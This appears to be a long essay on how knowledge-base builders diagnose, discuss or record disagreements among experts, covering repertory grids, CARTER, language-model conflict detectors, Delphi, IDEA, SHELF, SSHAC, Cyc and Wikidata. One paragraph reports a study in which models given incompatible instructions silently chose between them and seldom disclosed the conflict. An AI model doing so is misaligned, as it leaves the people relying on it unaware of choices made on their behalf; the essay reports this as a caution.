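Two ratings can differ by at most 4, so the largest possible difference over 11 techniques is 44. The geographers' ratings differed by a total of 4 on "interval data – nominal data", a match of 90.9, and by 23 on "requires no model – requires model", a match of 47.7. Two people choosing among the five ratings at random, with equal probability, would average a match of 60. The geographers' agreement about which techniques require a model was therefore no better than chance.

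Expert A thought that probability mapping, one of the disputed techniques, required a model, and expert B thought it did not. When the researchers asked about this, they found that the answer depended on what "model" meant. Grids that the experts made later hint at the difference. Expert A's included the attribute "requires a priori model", while expert B's included "incorporates geologic model". Averaging the original ratings would have put probability mapping near the middle of the scale, as a technique that half requires a model, which is not true in either sense of the word.

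Shaw and Gaines count scores above 80 as agreement and scores below 70 as disagreement. By that standard, the two geographers had consensus on four of the 12 attributes and conflict on five, although they worked very closely together.

A high score also needs checking. Expert A's "new geographical technique – old geographical technique" matched expert B's "not widely used – widely used" at 86.5. Old techniques are often popular, but age and popularity are different, and a builder who merged the two attributes would make errors once a new technique became popular. The score reflects only how the attributes sort the examples in the grid. To separate them, the builder can add a counterexample, such as a technique that is both new and popular, and ask for more ratings.

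Scores comparing whole grids are even harder to interpret. Expert B had a match for 71% of expert C's attributes, while C had a match for only 44% of B's. Shaw and Gaines infer that B had the deeper knowledge. But B had also listed the most attributes, 18 against C's 14, and a longer list is more likely to contain a match by chance.

With this method, no knowledge engineer has to accuse an expert of misusing a word, because the software calculates the matches from the experts' own ratings. But it requires many ratings. Each expert fills in one grid of their own and one for each colleague, so ten experts need 100 grids. If the grids are as large as those in the geographers' exchange, that means more than 13,000 ratings.

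### How much the early systems proved

Trice and Davis acknowledge that CARTER assumed two experts who could each solve the whole problem, shared a frame of reference and had equal influence. Many projects, such as the COVID-19 networks, instead bring together experts who each know only part of the subject. CARTER's matching also got worse when the two rule bases had few terms in common, and even different abbreviations could make it fail.

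The larger gap is that Trice and Davis assumed a reconciled rule base would perform better than either original, but never tested this. They acknowledge that some reconciled rule bases might perform worse than both. They also suggest that a surprising number of inconsistencies can be reconciled without argument or averaging, and cite the size of their catalogue as evidence. But the catalogue only lists ten kinds of discrepancy that the program can recognise. We can't tell from it how often experts accept the repairs, or whether the repairs are right.

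*Heuristics for Reconciling Independent Knowledge Bases* (Trice and Davis, 1993) reports a later, more realistic trial, using two knowledge bases that experts had independently developed to help novice statisticians diagnose faults in regression models. The program located a significant number of the discrepancies. It also helped the experts agree on a knowledge base for multicollinearity, a fault in which the explanatory variables are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. This shows that the method can produce agreement on a real subject, but showing that the agreed rules were better would require testing the two original knowledge bases and the agreed one on new regression problems with known faults.

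The grid study found differences worth discussing, but it too did not measure whether discussing them led to better advice. Advocates of formulas have much stronger evidence on this point, since they have tested performance weights on dozens of panels whose questions had known answers. The case for diagnosis in the 1980s and 1990s rests mainly on worked examples, which show convincingly that averaging can go wrong but not how often it does.

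Finding the cause of a disagreement did not become routine. *Extending the SISYPHUS III Experiment* proposes separate phases for comparing concepts, detecting conflicts and negotiating them, a sequence borrowed from software requirements engineering. It contrasts this with the usual practice in knowledge engineering, where the engineer largely decides which viewpoint to adopt.

### Language models as diagnosticians

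Language models can usually handle abbreviations that CARTER could not, and they can also read guidelines and web pages that nobody has turned into rules. Researchers tried them on several parts of the job in 2025 and 2026.

*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) comes closest to CARTER. It covers 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that doctors also use to protect the kidneys. A language model translated each recommendation into a logical rule with conditions and an action. A logic solver then checked whether any patient could meet the conditions of two rules that called for opposing actions.

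Such conflicts were common, but only 37 pairs of rules gave opposite advice about exactly the same patients. In another 115 pairs, a rule for a subgroup contradicted a rule for a wider group. The remaining 2,442 pairs, over nine tenths of the total, conflicted only for patients who met both sets of conditions. For example, one rule recommends the drug for chronic kidney disease and another warns against it in patients with low blood pressure. Each is reasonable until a patient has both conditions. This supports Trice and Davis's suspicion that many contradictions come from unstated conditions. But finding the condition may be the easier part, since someone still has to decide what to do for patients who have both.

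Xie and Du compared their system with language models that judged pairs of rules directly. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the real conflicts and raises few false alarms. Their system scored 0.861 and GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 0.298. The comparison favours their system because they built the test from its own output, corrected by clinicians, so a conflict it had never picked up could not count against it. Newer models might also do better than GPT-5.

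About a fifth of the 565 translated rules were wrong, and in more than half of those the model had dropped a condition that the guideline only implied. For instance, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule for everybody. Such an error can make two guidelines appear to conflict, so a builder who uses such a tool should check the original text before concluding that two medical societies disagree.

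A solver's output is also hard for most experts to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) covers rules for robots and drones of the kind that lawyers, ethicists and psychologists write. One rule might require a care robot to call for help within two minutes of a fall, while another forbids the call if the emergency is minor. Existing software reported the clash as a string of coded events. A language model turned this into a plain description of the situation, named the rules involved and suggested two repairs.

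In a small trial, two groups of experts each had 25 minutes to fix a set of four faulty rules. Both groups fixed all four with the language model, but when they worked on a different set without it, both ran out of time after fixing two. This is encouraging, though two groups is a very small sample. The researchers had also planted the contradictions, so there was no expert's reasoning behind them to discover. The trial tested whether people could make rules consistent, which is easier than finding out why two specialists wrote them differently.

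Suggesting a missing detail that would reconcile two claims is a separate skill, and Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) tested something very like it in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*. They gave 13 language models pairs of statements that seem to contradict each other and asked for an explanation that would make both true. For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" are compatible if one of her chores is buying coffee for her coworkers. Another language model judged an explanation successful if it was consistent with the first statement and, together with it, made the second likely. The best model succeeded on about 63% of 195 pairs, and the weakest on well under a fifth.

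An explanation can pass this test and still be false. For example, a model could reconcile the turkey rules by assuming that Kevin was thinking of winter and Mary of summer, but only Kevin and Mary could confirm this. It makes sense to put such explanations to the experts as questions, as CARTER did with its guesses. At a success rate of 63%, they would often be worth asking.

Other researchers have asked models only to name the type of disagreement. For *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan and colleagues (2025) collected 458 search queries and had experts label whether and why the retrieved pages differed. The answers may all be correct because the question was vague, and a reply should then combine them. The topic may be contested, and a reply should then present the competing views. Some pages may also be out of date or wrong. The pages differed in 297 queries, and experts blamed false information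 for only five of them. For most of the others, choosing one "right" source would have been a mistake. Even when the facts had changed, a majority vote would be risky, since most of the pages might be old.

Telling a language model the correct type of disagreement raised the share of appropriate responses by about 24 percentage points. This is some of the most direct evidence that the remedy should depend on the cause. It is a little weaker than it sounds, because the type also determined which response the graders counted as appropriate, so telling the model the type gave it a strong hint about how it would be graded.

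Models are only moderately good at identifying the type of disagreement. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested two Gemini models and 11 cheaper systems built for classification on 406 of the queries. The most accurate, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 70% of the time, compared with 35% for always answering "no conflict". Every system did badly at recognising false information, but the test included only four such cases, so that result means little. A 30% error rate is too high for merging knowledge unsupervised, but it is acceptable for sorting a long list of disagreements before people look at them.

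*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) sorted 402 conflicts between sources, again with a language model as the classifier. In 175 of them the sources used different scopes or definitions, in 103 they measured or estimated differently, and in 30 the facts had changed or the sources drew the boundaries of an event differently. The other 94, less than a quarter, were direct disagreements about what had happened. These conflicts are between documents, and experts may disagree for other reasons. But if the proportions are similar in a knowledge base, a builder who averages without first finding the cause will often average answers to different questions.

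A builder who wants a model to find such conflicts has to ask for them explicitly. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) instructed models to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of responses. When they carried out an ordinary task under the same instructions, they stated the incompatibility in only 7% of responses and mentioned no tension in half. A model asked to merge two experts' notes may likewise choose between them without mentioning it. Builders should therefore search for contradictions in a separate step and take the results back to the experts before merging anything.

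## The case for structured discussion led by a facilitator

CARTER could ask Kevin and Mary about sauces because its catalogue listed a missing condition as one reason for rules to clash. No catalogue covers every reason experts might disagree, but the experts can question each other. They may well spot a misread question, an unfamiliar report or a weak argument sooner than an outsider would. But they may also defer to the most senior person in the room. Structured discussion is meant to bring out the experts' reasons without letting status or stubbornness influence their answers.

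Designers of procedures for eliciting expert judgment disagree about how to do it. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Healthcare Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines for eliciting probabilities and found few points common to all of them. Two of those points were that experts should give reasons for their judgments and that each expert's role should be explicit.

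### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. In the standard version the experts never meet, and nobody knows who gave which answer.

1. A coordinator sends every expert the same questionnaire, and the experts return their answers and reasons privately.
2. The coordinator sends back a summary, such as the median and the range that covers the middle half of the answers, along with the reasons but no names.
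3. The experts revise their answers if they wish. Anyone still far from the median explains why.
4. The coordinator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing much, or for a fixed number of rounds, and reports the final median and spread.

Anonymity in Delphi lets a junior physician contradict a professor without either of them knowing it, and lets the professor change her mind without losing face. But the experts can't question each other directly. If one of them writes that pneumonia patients "usually" cough, a colleague who wonders whether that includes patients over 80 has to wait a round for an answer, and gets one only if the coordinator passes the question on. In some versions of Delphi, experts receive only the numbers from the previous round. Those in the minority then feel pressure to conform without hearing the majority's reasons.

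The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion among the experts. Each expert first researches the question alone and submits a private estimate. For a quantity, the estimate consists of the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Facilitators ask for the extremes first so that experts don't settle on a best guess and then add a little on either side.

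The experts choose their own confidence levels, so the facilitator has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose a physician's best guess is that 80% of pneumonia patients have a cough, and the physician is 60% confident that the true figure is between 60% and 90%. To get a range with 80% confidence, the facilitator multiplies each extreme's distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives 53% to 93%. This is only a rule of thumb, and it can produce impossible values that the facilitator has to cut off at 0% or 100%.

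The facilitator then shows the group all the estimates without names and asks what could make the true value higher or lower, and whether everyone read the question the same way. After the discussion, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these with a formula, often a simple average. The experts don't have to agree or announce a change of mind. IDEA is therefore a hybrid that uses discussion to improve the estimates and a formula to combine them.

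In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts produce the final answer as a group. They read a shared summary of the evidence, and each privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles. The facilitator displays the resulting distributions, and the experts explain why theirs differ. They then discuss what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing all their judgments and hearing the discussion.

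For the pneumonia question, the group might decide that this observer's median would be 78%, with quartiles of 70% and 84%. The facilitator fits a curve to these numbers and tells the experts some of what it implies, such as a one-in-twenty chance that the true share is below 58%. If the experts think that chance is too high or too low, they adjust the numbers.

A physician who still believes the answer is 65% can accept the group's distribution, because she is agreeing only that the imaginary observer could reasonably hold it after hearing everyone. But the group settles on that distribution in open conversation, which gives a forceful speaker more influence than Delphi or IDEA would. The private judgments help the facilitator see whether the final curve has drifted towards one person's starting point. Bojke and colleagues recommend that agencies assessing health technologies elicit individual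 beliefs and not rely on consensus methods alone, but they admit that there is little empirical evidence for almost any choice of method.

### Two studies of the same nuclear plants

One of the most elaborate procedures for structured discussion comes from earthquake engineering. A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed various strengths. The analyst needs to know where earthquakes may start, how large and frequent they are, and how shaking weakens with distance. In the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are so rare that experts must rely on judgment for much of this.

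In the 1980s the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might strike elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. Two large studies then estimated the hazard at nuclear plant sites. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, covered most of the same ones. Livermore asked individual experts about both the sources of earthquakes and the shaking they cause, then combined their judgments. EPRI put its experts on earthquake sources into teams and had its own analysts weight the models of shaking.

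The National Research Council, which later reviewed the episode, reports that the studies ranked the sites in about the same order. But Livermore's mean hazard was consistently higher, often by a large factor, while the medians were much closer. A few very high estimates can raise the mean a lot and barely change the median. For example, if four experts expect shaking of a certain strength 1, 2, 3 and 4 times in a million years, and a fifth expects it 1,000 times, the median is 3 and the mean is 202.

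Livermore's first investigation found three technical differences between the studies. They had used different minimum earthquake sizes and different models of shaking, and only Livermore had corrected for local ground conditions. This explained how the results differed, but not why competent scientists with much the same data had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the problem to the way the studies had elicited the experts' judgments. Once the researchers allowed for that, the gap between the mean hazard estimates shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

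In 1993 the commission, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which designed the procedure that now bears its name. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee's report, concluded that differences between seismic hazard studies are "procedural rather than technical". That conclusion is stronger than the committee's own evidence supports. The committee acknowledged that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation for the gap between Livermore and EPRI, and it chose not to investigate the gap in detail. Livermore's finding that most of the gap disappears after allowing for elicitation supports the conclusion better than anything the committee added.

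### Experts as evaluators

*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) summarizes the committee's advice and lists the faults of earlier studies. Experts spent too little time face to face. Sponsors chose in advance the formula for combining answers, and nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result. Experts were also unsure of their role. A geologist might argue for her own theory, judge its rivals and estimate what her profession thought, all in the same answer.

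The committee defined four separate roles. A proponent argues for a model, and a resource expert explains a set of data without arguing for anything. An evaluator weighs all the models, and an integrator estimates the range of views in the profession. Members of a SSHAC panel act first as evaluators and later as integrators, while outside proponents defend their models to the panel.

A panel member can temporarily act as a proponent to explain her own model, provided everyone knows that she has changed roles. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) reports that experts who have done this have revealed weaknesses in their own models, and sometimes proposed that the study not use them. An expert who had come only to defend a theory would be unlikely to do that.

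A technical facilitator/integrator, usually a group of two or three people, leads the discussion. They question each expert individually before and after the workshops. In the workshops, they separate the possible sources of a disagreement, such as scientific hypotheses, interpretations of data, parameter values and the size of the uncertainties. Two seismologists who disagree about the hazard at a site may accept the same faults and earthquake records, and differ only over how quickly shaking weakens with distance. They can then focus their discussion on that question. Budnitz and colleagues think that isolating disagreements in this way may lead experts to agree on the science, although they don't measure how often it does.

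The facilitator also uses active listening, a technique borrowed from education. The group treats an argument as fully understood only when each listener can explain it back to the person who made it, whether or not the listener agrees. With this technique, the geographers who used "model" in two senses would probably have discovered the problem within minutes.

Later guidance adds precautions against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number already in mind. Analysts show early results only as ratios to a base case, so experts can see which inputs matter without learning whether the site's hazard looks high or low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also advises teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because people who have put a lot of work into a model are reluctant to change it.

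The committee hoped to weight all the experts equally at the end, but thought this made sense only if they were equally informed and credible, and either independent or about equally dependent on each other. Seismologists with similar training and data are never independent. The committee therefore had them share data, models and arguments to give them as much in common as possible.

Having experts share their evidence is almost the opposite of the advice to recruit varied experts and take a simple average of their judgments. Sharing evidence corrects the mistakes of experts who hadn't seen it, but it may also lead the whole panel to accept the same wrong argument. The procedure offers some protection against this because panel members are also asked to represent respectable views that none of them hold.

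### Four meanings of consensus

The committee thought many panels had failed because they sought the wrong kind of agreement. It distinguished four types of consensus, which are easiest to see with an example, such as estimating the largest earthquake a fault can produce.

1. Every expert believes in the same value, say magnitude 7.0.
2. Every expert believes in the same probability distribution, say a 30% chance that the maximum is 6.5 and a 70% chance that it is 7.0.
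3. The experts believe in different distributions, but agree that a particular combined distribution represents them as a group.
4. The experts agree that a particular combined distribution represents the scientific community as a whole.

SSHAC aims for the fourth type, agreement on how to represent the community's range of opinion. Budnitz and colleagues found that experts with real scientific disagreements reach this much more easily than agreement on the science. An expert who is sure that the fault cannot produce an earthquake above magnitude 6.5 can still accept that half of her colleagues think it can. The facilitator says from the start that the panel will not pick a winning model and that the process has not failed if its members still disagree at the end, so they have much less incentive to wear opponents down.

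The panel therefore answers in two stages. Each expert first gives a personal evaluation, with its uncertainty, and then estimates the distribution that the informed community would give. For the second stage, the experts have to imagine that this community has seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions as the panel.

An accurate summary of an expert community's views may be close to the view of SHELF's impartial observer, but the two can differ. If most seismologists held a view for poor reasons and would keep it even after a workshop, the observer would discount it, while the summary would include it at full weight. A builder who wants a system to give the best available advice would prefer the observer's view. A regulator who has to show that a study left out no serious body of opinion has more reason to want the summary.

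### One expert in five, or one in a hundred

An earlier hazard study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII would occur throughout the northeastern United States. Intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, means total destruction. If such an expert is one of five equally weighted panelists, and the other four see no chance of this, the combined probability is 20%. Reducing the expert's weight is common sense, but a facilitator who does so seems to be substituting a personal opinion for the panel's.

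The committee's solution is to ask the panel how many specialists in the field would support the view. All five members, including the outlier, may agree that only one in a hundred would. The panel then over-represents his view as a sample of the profession, so the facilitator can give it a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.2, which lowers the combined probability to 1%. Pollsters make a similar correction when their sample contains too many pensioners.

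This is fairer than overruling him, because it depends on a fact he may accept himself, but how many people support him doesn't show whether he is right. The committee calls someone an outlier only if his interpretation is far from everyone else's and the others think he can't support it with solid data or reasoning. An expert who is right before everyone else could meet both conditions. His main protection is the chance to explain himself in the workshops before anyone discusses weights.

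An outlier can dominate an average even with a tiny weight. The five experts expected strong shaking 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 times in a million years, a mean of 202. If the fifth expert gets a weight of 0.01 and the others share the rest equally, the mean falls to about 12.5, but 10 of that still comes from the fifth.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now tells teams to leave out interpretations they consider indefensible instead of giving them low weights, partly because low-weight views can affect the results in unforeseen ways. Leaving these views out prevents such effects. It also means that the team decides which views to include by judging the arguments, not by counting supporters. It is therefore very important that the team explain its exclusions, which the guidelines require it to document.

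### What the National Research Council doubted

The National Research Council panel that reviewed the committee's work liked the idea of a technical facilitator and was impressed by two workshops on ground motion where the committee tried it. By the end of the second workshop, the experts agreed so broadly that the panel saw an opportunity for a standard model of shaking in the eastern United States. The experts agreed on the science itself, which the procedure does not require. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one subject and from workshops that the procedure's designers organized.

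The reviewers were not sure that experts can judge what the whole informed community thinks on every relevant issue. This doubt is serious because both the fourth type of consensus and the weight of one in a hundred depend on such judgments. People often overestimate how many colleagues share their opinions. A survey of the profession could check the experts' judgments, although its respondents would not have heard the panel's discussions.

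The reviewers also complained that the committee cited only the studies by Livermore and EPRI, though it said it had drawn its lessons from many, and that it never gave the detailed account of those lessons they had asked for. Some of its statistical methods seemed more sophisticated than the data justified. The reviewers suggested that combining the experts' views by judgment, which relies heavily on the facilitator, might be at least as valid as using a formula.

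Their last objection was cost. They expected sponsors to use the full procedure almost exclusively for major critical facilities, and thought simpler methods were appropriate elsewhere. They also felt the report gave so much space to the most elaborate version that readers might think success depended on it.

### Later revisions

The committee had defined four levels of study, which its successors kept.

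| Level | Who makes the judgments | Contact with other experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Little or none beyond reading their work |
| 2 | A small team | The team contacts proponents and resource experts individually |
| 3 | A larger team, which builds one joint model | Proponents and resource experts debate in workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or small teams, who each build a model for the facilitator to combine | The same workshops, plus separate meetings with the facilitator |

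The 1997 report dealt mainly with Level 4. About 40 scientists and engineers, including four who had helped write that report, attended workshops in 2009. The workshops led to the USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, which made practical recommendations to the commission. *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (Kammerer and Ake, 2012) then gave more detailed instructions for those levels. The 2018 guidelines added instructions for Levels 1 and 2 and required independent reviewers to follow every study from the start.

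The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists ten studies completed or begun since the 2012 guidance, all at Level 3, in which a team debates the evidence and produces a single model. This approach seems to have become more common than the one the original committee considered its main achievement, in which a facilitator combines the judgments of a panel. The team approach is simpler, but if a member gives way to a dominant colleague, no separate model records her view, so the outside reviewers who observe the meetings matter more.

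The aim also changed, from representing the views of the informed technical community to representing the full range of "technically defensible interpretations" in the 2018 guidelines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), which adapts the procedure to other technical fields, again refers to the community's views. The two aims differ whenever a popular view is weak or a good one has few supporters.

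Engineers continue to extend the procedure. *Documentation Report for SSHAC level 2* (Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) applied it to how local ground conditions alter shaking, which hazard studies had often analysed outside the SSHAC process. At both test sites, some parts of this analysis were at least as uncertain as the earthquake sources and ground motion. A less systematic study could easily have missed this uncertainty.

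The procedure's main weakness is that nobody can test the result directly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range of interpretations. Confidence has to come from following the steps and from the reviewers' endorsement. A SSHAC team could follow every step and still produce a range that is too narrow, an error that Cooke's seed questions can reveal in an individual expert's ranges. Nobody can wait to observe shaking expected once in 10,000 years, but seed questions about smaller, more frequent earthquakes could test part of the team's judgment.

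### Using the procedure on a smaller budget

A Level 3 study needs a team of at least five people for earthquake sources and another team for ground motion. It also needs reviewers (ideally five), three workshops and about four formal working meetings. Someone building a medical knowledge base could not do this for every disputed rule.

The committee intended this treatment for only some questions. Its example is a bridge in southeastern Illinois. For an ordinary bridge, a small team can read the existing studies and represent the range of opinion in them. If the bridge is the largest suspension bridge in the Midwest, and federal money depends on disputed evidence of large prehistoric earthquakes, the sponsor can pay for workshops on that dispute and handle everything else at Level 1.

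A knowledge engineer can choose in the same way, by first checking which disagreements change the system's advice. If two specialists disagree about a probability but either number leads to the same recommended treatment, the engineer can average the two. If the recommendation changes, the specialists can each write down an answer, explain each other's reasoning back to one another, and then answer again in private. This takes two experts and a facilitator an hour or two, and it uses several of the safeguards in IDEA and SSHAC without the cost of a nuclear study.

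## The case for recording the disagreement instead of resolving it

Two specialists can fully understand each other's reasoning and still recommend different treatments. The builder of a knowledge base can average their answers anyway, or store both under the specialists' names so that users can see the disagreement. Some of the most developed arguments for storing both come from climate policy, where experts hold different theories and many different people use their answers.

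### What a count of experts can show

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) advises analysts who have trouble combining experts' opinions to treat the trouble as a warning and look for a kind of analysis that doesn't need a combined opinion. One of his arguments is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. If six in ten glaciologists expect a glacier to disappear by 2050, the chance that it will isn't necessarily 60%.

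The same 60% majority can imply very different probabilities that the majority is right, even among the ideal voters of Condorcet's theorem. Suppose that each voter is independently right 60% of the time, and that both answers were equally likely to begin with. Each vote by which one side leads multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A six-to-four split is a lead of two votes, which gives odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69%. If 100 experts split sixty to forty, the lead is 20 votes and the odds are over 3,000 to 1. But if the six experts in the smaller group took their answer from one textbook and the four from another, there are in effect only two votes, one on each side, and the probability is 50%.

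When experts are certain of their answers, an equally weighted linear pool gives the share of experts on each side, which shouldn't be mistaken for the probability that the side is right. A regulator would make a similar mistake by reading the composite distribution from a SSHAC panel as the chance of an earthquake instead of a description of what seismologists think. A count of experts is still evidence, but to turn it into a probability, the builder has to know how competent the experts are and how much their opinions depend on each other's.

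### Averaging parameters and averaging models

Keith is less worried about averaging when experts share a model and disagree only about a number in it. If two scientists agree that the risk from radiation rises in proportion to the dose but disagree about how steeply, the true slope could be halfway between their estimates.

Averaging experts' estimates loses information when they disagree about the model. Suppose one scientist's theory implies 50 extra cancers per 100,000 people at a certain low dose, and another's implies none because the dose is below a threshold. The average is 25, which is wrong under either theory. It may still be useful to an official who thinks the theories equally likely and wants only the expected number of cancers. But if later research confirms the threshold, the builder of the knowledge base can drop the failed theory only if they stored both theories rather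 than just the average.

Morgan (2014) takes a similar position in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*. Combining judgments can make sense if the experts have much the same understanding of the underlying science. If they don't, he would run the whole analysis separately with each expert's judgments and see how far the results differ. He also asks whether a topic has experts whose knowledge supports predictions at all. If not, carefully recording experts' opinions is no more useful than averaging them. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on the same work, he warns against using elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

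Morgan and Keith followed this approach in 1995, when they interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists and showed each scientist's probability distribution separately. Readers can then tell whether a middling average comes from general agreement or from two camps on either side of it. On most questions, the scientists disagreed more than consensus documents tended to suggest.

*Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a paper on two flame retardants, makes the same point about official risk assessments. Its separate record preserved views that only one or a few experts raised, such as an ethical case for restricting the chemicals before anyone had proved them toxic. That argument is about who should bear the risk while scientists are unsure, so it would be easy to lose in an average of toxicity estimates.

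### Who will use the answer

Keith thinks analysts of climate policy too often write as if they were advising a "benevolent world dictator" who will weigh the costs and benefits for everyone. Such a ruler would want a single calculation that runs from emissions through warming to economic damage, and an analyst can finish it only by combining experts' opinions at every uncertain step. This calculation also tends to hide how much the effects vary from place to place.

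No single ruler makes decisions for the whole world. A port authority choosing the height of a quay needs to know the local sea level, but may not need an estimate of damage to the world economy. Keith expects narrower analyses to give more robust results and to rely less on combined expert opinions.

A physician who consults a medical knowledge base while treating a patient needs a recommendation, preferably with a warning if specialists disagree about it. A researcher planning a trial is more interested in the disagreement, because it suggests what to test. If the builder stores only an average of their opinions, neither reader can tell that the specialists disagree.

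### Rules with their authors' names attached

The simplest way to keep both views is to label each rule or probability with the name of the expert who supplied it. O'Leary describes early expert systems that stored either a separate set of rules for each expert or a single set of rules with several sets of weights. Keeping every annotator's label in a training set, instead of only the majority label, is the same idea.

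Labelling also lets the builder put off combining the answers until somebody runs the system. Chris Dungan and John Chandler averaged weights from four sources while building an expert system for auditors. If they had stored the weights separately, the program could have averaged them at each consultation, and if one source later gave different weights, they would have had to change only that source's numbers. Steven LeClair's 1985 system let the user choose whether to follow one expert or average several.

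Aquinas, a tool that John Boose and Jeffrey Bradshaw developed at Boeing, collected experts' knowledge in repertory grids and let users ask for dissenting opinions. This is a good compromise for busy users, who can take the main advice and look at the objections only when the decision is important. Shaw and Gaines approve of the feature and add that users differ as much as experts do. A user who shares a vocabulary with only one of two experts may get little from the other's advice, however good it is.

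A builder who averages experts' probabilities can hide their disagreement. For Pathfinder, a Bayesian network for diagnosing lymph node diseases, two pathologists gave probabilities for how many abnormal cells of one type would appear on a slide, in six categories from "absent" to "sheets". For one disease, the first pathologist was certain of "sheets". The second gave that category no chance and put 60% on "few", 20% on "many" and 20% on "striking". Their average gives "sheets" 50% and "few" 30%. A program that uses it will treat a slide with few such cells as moderately good evidence for the disease, even though the first pathologist thinks such a slide rules the disease out and the second thinks it is what the disease usually looks like.

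### Cyc's microtheories

A program that records which expert supplied each rule also has to keep incompatible rules apart while it reasons. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a program that uses two incompatible rules in one chain of reasoning can prove anything.

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began in 1984, is a very large attempt to write down common sense by hand. Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that it held about a million assertions by then, such as that you have to be awake to eat. At first the team put all assertions into one pool and gave each a numerical certainty. They gave up the numbers because dozens of people were inventing them for hundreds of thousands of rules. Lenat explains that builders who work this way end up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Cyc now treats most assertions as true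 by default and records comparisons such as "X is more likely than Y" where they matter.

The common pool did not last either. In *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, Lenat (1998) recalls that fitting every rule into the same world became harder and harder. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, his team divided it into hundreds of contexts, also known as microtheories. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, defines a microtheory in its glossary entry *Microtheory* as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. The assertions within a microtheory should be consistent, but two microtheories can contradict each other.

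For example, one context contains the assertion that you can usually see people's noses, and another, which assumes total darkness, contains the assertion that you can't see anything. When Cyc imports the assertion about noses into another context, it has to add any assumptions that the new context doesn't share. The assertion becomes "if there is enough light, you can usually see people's noses", which is also true in the dark. CARTER repaired the turkey rules in much the same way, by adding the sauce, but Cyc adds the condition only when it moves the assertion.

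Microtheories can also hold rival theories. Philosophers have disagreed about time for millennia. Lenat's team wrote several models of it, each in its own context, instead of trying to find the one correct account. Together, these models cover the common cases.

Lenat admits that the first version worked badly. Importing assertions took so much computation that the team allowed only trivial imports, which sometimes kept the program from combining assertions from different contexts. For example, one context might contain the rule that patients with fluid on the lung need a scan, and another might record that a certain patient had fluid on the lung. A physician asking from a third context whether that patient needed a scan might get no answer, because one of the two assertions would not import. The team also found it hard to decide which context an assertion belonged in.

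The most serious problem for recording disagreements was that the engineers rarely wrote out each context's assumptions, because they saw little short-term benefit in it. Readers need those assumptions to find out why two contexts disagree. Lenat proposed describing every context by its position on 12 dimensions, including time, place, culture and justification. He expected this to make importing easier, but had not yet shown that it did.

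In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, the philosopher Copeland (1997) also criticized the project, calling its solutions to several old problems, including how to reason from inconsistent beliefs, "disappointingly weak". Separate contexts stop a contradiction from spreading, but they don't help anyone choose between two contexts that give opposite answers to the same question.

### Sources and ranks in Wikidata

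Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers and their programs edit, uses a simpler method. An editor who finds two birth years for a medieval king can enter both as separate statements, each with its own reference. Editors can also add qualifiers to a statement, such as the census date for a city's population, which shows that many apparent conflicts are statements about different times.

Every statement has one of three ranks. Editors give the preferred rank to the most current or best-supported statement and leave most others at normal. They use the deprecated rank for statements known to be wrong, such as a misprint in a reference book. Simple queries return the preferred statements if there are any, and otherwise all the normal ones. Someone who wants one birth year will often get one, and a historian can still look up the others.

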